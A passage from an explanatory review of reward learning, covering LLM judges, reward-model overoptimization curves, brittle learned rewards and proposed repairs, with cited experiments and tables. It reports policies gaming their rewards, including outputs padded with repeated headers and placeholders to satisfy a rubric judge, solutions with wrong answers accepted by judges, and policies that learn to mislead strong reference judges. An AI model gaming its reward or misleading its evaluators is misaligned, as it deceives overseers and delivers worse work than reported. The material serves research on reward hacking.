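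One judge with 4 billion parameters trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When the judge answered without reasoning, larger policies reached higher ratings, so a judge can usefully train a policy twice its size. Larger judges also helped. A 4-billion policy trained by a 14-billion judge was rated about as highly (1,630 points) as an 8-billion policy trained by the 4-billion judge (1,645). The judge and the policy therefore contribute separately to the result, as the second reading would predict.

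The same experiments give mixed evidence for written reasoning. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories, at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Raychev and colleagues point out that the two kinds of judge also had different training methods, and that the reference answers without reasoning, so it may favor the same stories as judges that also answer that way. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the policies trained by the judges that didn't reason in 42, which is close to even.

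Benchmark accuracy thus does not reliably predict how well a judge will train a policy. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) had already concluded this about reward models in general. Better benchmarks may be more predictive. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher accuracy on its hard comparisons produced policies less biased toward style, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its results match the quality of trained policies much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

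The most direct test would be to train policies from several model families against one judge that judges in words, but none of these studies does this. The evidence so far suggests that judging is separate enough from the policy for a judge to select among the outputs of unfamiliar models. Judges have also worked as a training signal for models of different sizes within one family. Conventional reward models have often failed when used to train policies from different starting models.

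### Asking about outcomes, not moves

With a language model judge, the developer states the goal in words instead of inferring it from one person's behavior, and labeled comparisons mainly teach the judge how to apply such statements. The judge's success therefore supports keeping a description of the goal separate from the policy that pursues it, but it doesn't support the reward-transfer argument's third premise, that an observer can recover the reward from behavior.

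These experiments all involve text, and none changes a transition law. But when a robot has to practice, a judge could score each attempt, which an instruction can't do. Suppose a model with a view of the kitchen judges whether the plate is on the stove. If it has learned about gas stoves, it will accept a plate resting on the grates, even though the engineer's height limit rejects it. A robot with a heavier arm could then practice until the judge accepted the result. That would be transfer in Russell's sense, and it would depend on what the judge learned through imitation.

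The wording of the question matters. "Has the walker arrived?" means the same before and after the flood, but the answer to "Is stepping onto the bridge a good move?" depends on whether the bridge is standing, and a judge that doesn't know about the flood will keep approving the step. A reward made of log-probabilities has the same weakness, as does any reward model that scores intermediate steps by how likely they are to lead to success. Asking only about outcomes protects a judge from this weakness in much the same way that Fu and colleagues protected a learned reward by making it depend only on the state.

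## What the brittleness of reward models shows

Judging only outcomes does not help if the judge gets some of them wrong. Every learned reward has such errors, and training a policy on the reward can make rare errors common. Overoptimization means optimizing a learned reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. It is the most direct evidence against Ng and Russell's claim that rewards are robust, unless it only shows that people have learned the rewards from too little data.

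### How optimization finds the errors

Developers fit a reward model to comparisons of responses from one source, often the model they are about to train. Its errors may be small on average over those responses, but training then changes which responses the policy writes. If the reward model's score is the true reward r* plus an error e, the best policy under a drift penalty of weight β is proportional to

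π_ref(y | x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) · exp(e(x, y)/β)

The last factor raises the probability of every response the reward model overrates, just as the middle factor raises the probability of good responses.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one has a true reward of −1 but gets a score of 3. This reward model misranks only one random pair in 500, so it would score very well on a benchmark. Yet the best policy under this reward model writes the bad response 2 percent of the time with β = 1, 29 percent with β = 0.5, and 96 percent with β = 0.3.

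The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward hacking generally develops. Early in training, outputs with high scores are usually good. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The scores of these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

In overoptimization, the reward fails in its original environment because the policy has changed. The transition law stays the same throughout, and the prompts can too, so this is not a failure to transfer in Russell's sense.

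### The curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this in detail, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

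Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. When the smaller model picked the best of n responses, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

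The downturn implies errors other than independent, normally distributed noise, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses. If the score were the true reward plus independent normal noise, picking higher scores would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once did not help. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

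Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar curve for a judge that applies written criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge which of a rubric's criteria each response met. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses on this test.

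The two judges' scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent. On science questions the stronger judge's score fell further, by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge couldn't explain this divergence, because it would only shift that judge's whole curve up or down. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the length limit.

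### A reward that works for only one policy

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also tested the finished reward by freezing it and using it to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment.

One of their environments was Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. A program compared 2,000 pairs of short movement clips by their true reward, and a network learned a reward function from these comparisons while a first policy trained on it. The researchers varied the first policy's training between 1 million and 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the first policy but worsened the performance of new policies trained on the frozen learned reward.

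They hypothesize that a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little of the information an untrained policy needs about how bad movement differs from mediocre movement. Extra policy training did not cause this harm in a small grid world.

A larger grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one, showed the errors directly. The first policy rarely left the inner room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the network's scores outside it, and some of those scores were higher than any inside. Some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

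McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that passes only the first test has really learned a policy rather than a reward. It used its reward model as a training aid, much as GAIL uses its discriminator. This is a more basic failure than the one at the flooded river, because nothing in the environment changed. It also occurred even though Half-Cheetah has a compact true reward, essentially forward speed minus a penalty for effort.

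Reward models can fail this way even when they are trained on true reward values instead of comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained on the true rewards along an expert's paths through a grid world. The network reproduced those rewards closely but had learned a different rule. In a modified environment, that rule would send the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of 0. The expert's paths didn't include situations where the two rules gave clearly different rewards.

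### Wording, length and convincing wrong answers

Reward models for language have similar gaps. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of a reward-model benchmark in ways that should not change which response is better. Accuracy fell substantially across reward models, often to below chance. The most artificial alterations usually lowered accuracy the most, but natural ones also caused large drops.

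Length also still affects scores. On RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for a reward model from Allen AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork, although their training was meant to remove length bias. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so these correlations don't show how much of the effect is error.

Asking a language model for the reward in words doesn't remove this brittleness. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics, with a frozen language model as the judge and only source of reward. The judge received the problem and the solution, and its probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No" determined the score. The table gives percentages on held-out problems before and after 150 training steps. In the last row, the reward came from the correct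 answers instead of the judge.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| correct answers | 1.5B | – | 61 → 65 |

Accuracy never clearly improved in any of the twelve pairs of judge and policy, so these runs lack even the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of the runs. One solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was correct until its last line, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

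The larger policy could improve, since it gained about 5 points on a bigger test when trained with correct answers. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with correct answers, so its lack of progress under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge, though its collapse under the weaker judges is informative about them.

Judges that write out their reasoning might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference for quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train policies. When the judges gave a score directly, the policies' scores from the reference eventually fell, as usual. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first reached very high scores from both the judges and the reference.

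The researchers read the responses and found that these policies had learned to mislead the reference judge instead of answering well. The same behavior misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. A rising score from a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence of quality, but a falling score, as in the medical experiment, is harder to dismiss because training pushed toward higher scores.

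Whether a flaw in a reward model matters also depends on the policy being trained. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the paper's policy fell into any of 14 families of known exploits. A different policy may produce other patterns at the start and so exploit errors that the first policy never reached. This could explain both McKinney and colleagues' results and the finding in *RewardBench 2* that good reward models often work poorly for training policies whose starting model differs from their own.

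### Direct training on preferences fails too

If a separate reward model caused the trouble, methods without one should avoid it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings of the drift penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

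All three methods overoptimized. As the policies drifted further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. After controlling for model size, how accurately a policy's implicit reward ranked responses barely predicted how well the policy wrote.

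Their explanation starts with the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody evaluates the third. DPO's objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so any policy that makes them equally probable is optimal. That includes a policy that gives them 50 percent each and one that gives them 1 percent each and the third 98 percent.

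An explicit reward model has the same gap. It would give the first two responses equal scores, but the third could have any score. If that score is high, reinforcement learning will train the policy to produce the third response.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit that applies however a policy uses the comparisons, with or without a reward model. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and drifts by at most K in KL divergence can gain no more than

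σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is simple. A response that nobody has compared is average as far as anyone can tell, so the policy can at best pick the winner among the responses in the data, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. With p = 1 and no limit on drift, the bound is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000.

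Experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward fit this pattern. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model.

So overoptimization gives no reason to prefer a policy trained directly on comparisons over a reward learned from the same comparisons, since both can go wrong where the comparisons don't settle which response is better. Plain imitation differs because it reproduces the data's errors at their original rate. A policy cloned from the 1,000 responses in the earlier example would write the bad one about once in every 1,000 responses.

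### Two inferences

This brittleness reveals a real disadvantage of rewards, and one could conclude from it that rewards aren't robust and the reward-transfer argument therefore fails. A cloned policy has to be right in the situations it gets into, whereas a reward must not be too high anywhere the optimizer can reach, including places that no demonstrator or labeler considered. When the environment changes, the optimizer can reach new places, so the reward has to meet a harder requirement just when it is supposed to be most useful.

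But the evidence concerns estimated rewards. In Wang's experiment, replacing the judge with correct answers turned flat accuracy into a gain for the larger policy, using the same training recipe. In the maze and ant experiments, the true reward did better than any learned one after the change. These comparisons count against the learned rewards, not against the idea of keeping a reward fixed and computing a new policy from it. (Optimization can still fail with a correct reward, as it did for one of the robot policies.)

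The other inference is that brittleness results from narrow data and weak identifiability, and so doesn't count against the argument about the true reward. If so, more varied data should reduce errors even when the amount of data stays the same. The Half-Cheetah results fit this, since 2,000 comparisons from a less practiced policy produced a more reusable reward than 2,000 from an expert one. The grid-world network that learned from true values fits it too. Restricting the reward to the right inputs should also help, and it did when Fu and colleagues excluded the action and when PARED excluded length.

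This explanation is better supported than the first, but it defends less of the argument than it seems to. When nobody can write down the true reward, following Ng and Russell's advice requires an estimate that is good enough to optimize, and defending only the true reward doesn't provide one. People can also blame any failure on narrow data unless they say in advance how much variety would be enough.

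The limit that Aouad and colleagues prove rises by less than 40 percent with 500 times as many comparisons. But their proof assumes that each response's reward is independent of every other's, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the next. The first premise of the reward-transfer argument contradicts this assumption. If a reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, a modest number of well-chosen comparisons can determine it for every response. The experiments suggest that current reward models gain less from such structure than the argument requires, at least on varied chat prompts, where a compact reward may not exist.

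### What the repairs restore

A repair can either stop or slow the optimization before the reward's errors dominate, or make the reward correct in more situations. Only the second kind helps a reward transfer to new conditions. The drift penalty is the first kind, since Gao and colleagues found that it works like early stopping.

Refitting the reward as the policy changes, as PARED does, corrects errors near the current policy and can keep training on course for a long time. But a reward that needs new data whenever the policy changes would also need new data after the environment changes, so refitting relies on more supervision instead of transfer.

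Rubric dropout removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on science questions fell by 16.4 points after its peak instead of 21.5. The peak rose only slightly, from 67.5 to 69.8 percent in science and from 31.2 to 31.5 percent in medicine. The policy therefore learned about as much from the rubrics as before and lost less of it afterward. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than using the rubrics unchanged.

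An ensemble averages the scores of several reward networks. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so averaging reduces the effect of one network's mistaken high score. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, an ensemble of five eliminated the failures, and every new policy did at least as well as the first. The ensemble therefore made the reward reusable for training new policies, rather than only limiting how far a policy could optimize it, although the environment was tiny and unchanged. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its networks share.

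Results with language models are less encouraging. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares several repairs on a policy with half a billion parameters. The table gives each method's highest gain, as measured by a separate, stronger reward model. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms without a repair.

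| Method | Highest gain |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 |
| InfoRM, a different way of training the reward model | 0.87 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 |

The last two rows are robust objectives, which assume that the true reward lies within some distance of the learned one. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, and its errors on the two may total as much as 1.5. A policy that maximizes its worst-case reward chooses each response half the time, ignoring the ranking. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same possible reward. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses the first response 83 percent of the time, because passing up a response that is probably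 better is also a risk.

Most of the repairs reduced improvement on balance, at least as measured by each run's peak. The regret objective raised the peak, so it got more out of the same imperfect reward. It did this by hedging, without correcting the reward model's errors. The researchers also tuned its settings with the stronger reward model, which a developer facing new conditions would not have.

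Repairs that change the reward itself have mixed results. According to *reWordBench*, training reward models to be consistent under paraphrase also made them more robust to other alterations, which is a modest form of generalization. But when *One Bias After Another* applied a length correction outside the data it came from, the correlation between the Allen AI model's scores and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that fixing one bias redirects optimization toward others.

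None of these tests changes the environment's transition dynamics, so at best they show that a repaired reward can still work under more optimization, with a different policy or with different wording.

### A comparison that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need a known true reward and an adjustable transition law. The simulated robot arm with delayed commands would provide both. Researchers would collect demonstrations and comparisons under some delays and hold out others. From the same data and the same pretrained network, they would then measure success in five cases:

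1. a new policy trained on the true reward under an unseen delay
2. a new policy trained on the frozen learned reward under that delay
3. new policies trained on each of the two rewards under a familiar delay
4. a policy trained directly on the data, with the delay as an input, under the unseen delay
5. the same policy after a few new demonstrations that cost about as much as the practice in case 2

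The third case, McKinney and colleagues' test, separates brittleness from failure to transfer. Suppose the true reward leads to 95 percent success under the familiar delay and 90 percent under the new one, while the learned reward leads to 85 and 60 percent. The learned reward does 10 points worse than the true reward under the familiar delay and 30 points worse under the new one, so the change in delay adds 20 points to the gap.

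The simulator should measure success, because policies can mislead even a strong judge. The researchers should also decide when to stop training without looking at true success under the new delay. Most comparisons of repairs report the highest true score reached during training, which assumes that someone can see that score and stop there.

The number of different delays in the data should vary, say from one to eight, while the total amount of data stays constant. If brittleness comes from narrow data, the gap between the learned and the true reward should close as the number of delays grows. If brittleness has a deeper cause, the gap should remain. Even if the gap closes, that would not vindicate the reward-transfer argument, because the directly trained policy learns from the same delays. The argument holds only if the learned reward beats that policy, and does so with fewer delays or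 under delays further from those in the data.

Villin and colleagues' simulations come closest to this, and the benefit they found from varied transition laws fits the narrow-data explanation. But their environments had 20 states, where rewards couldn't have stray high scores like those a neural network produces, and the simulations didn't include a policy that sees the transition law.
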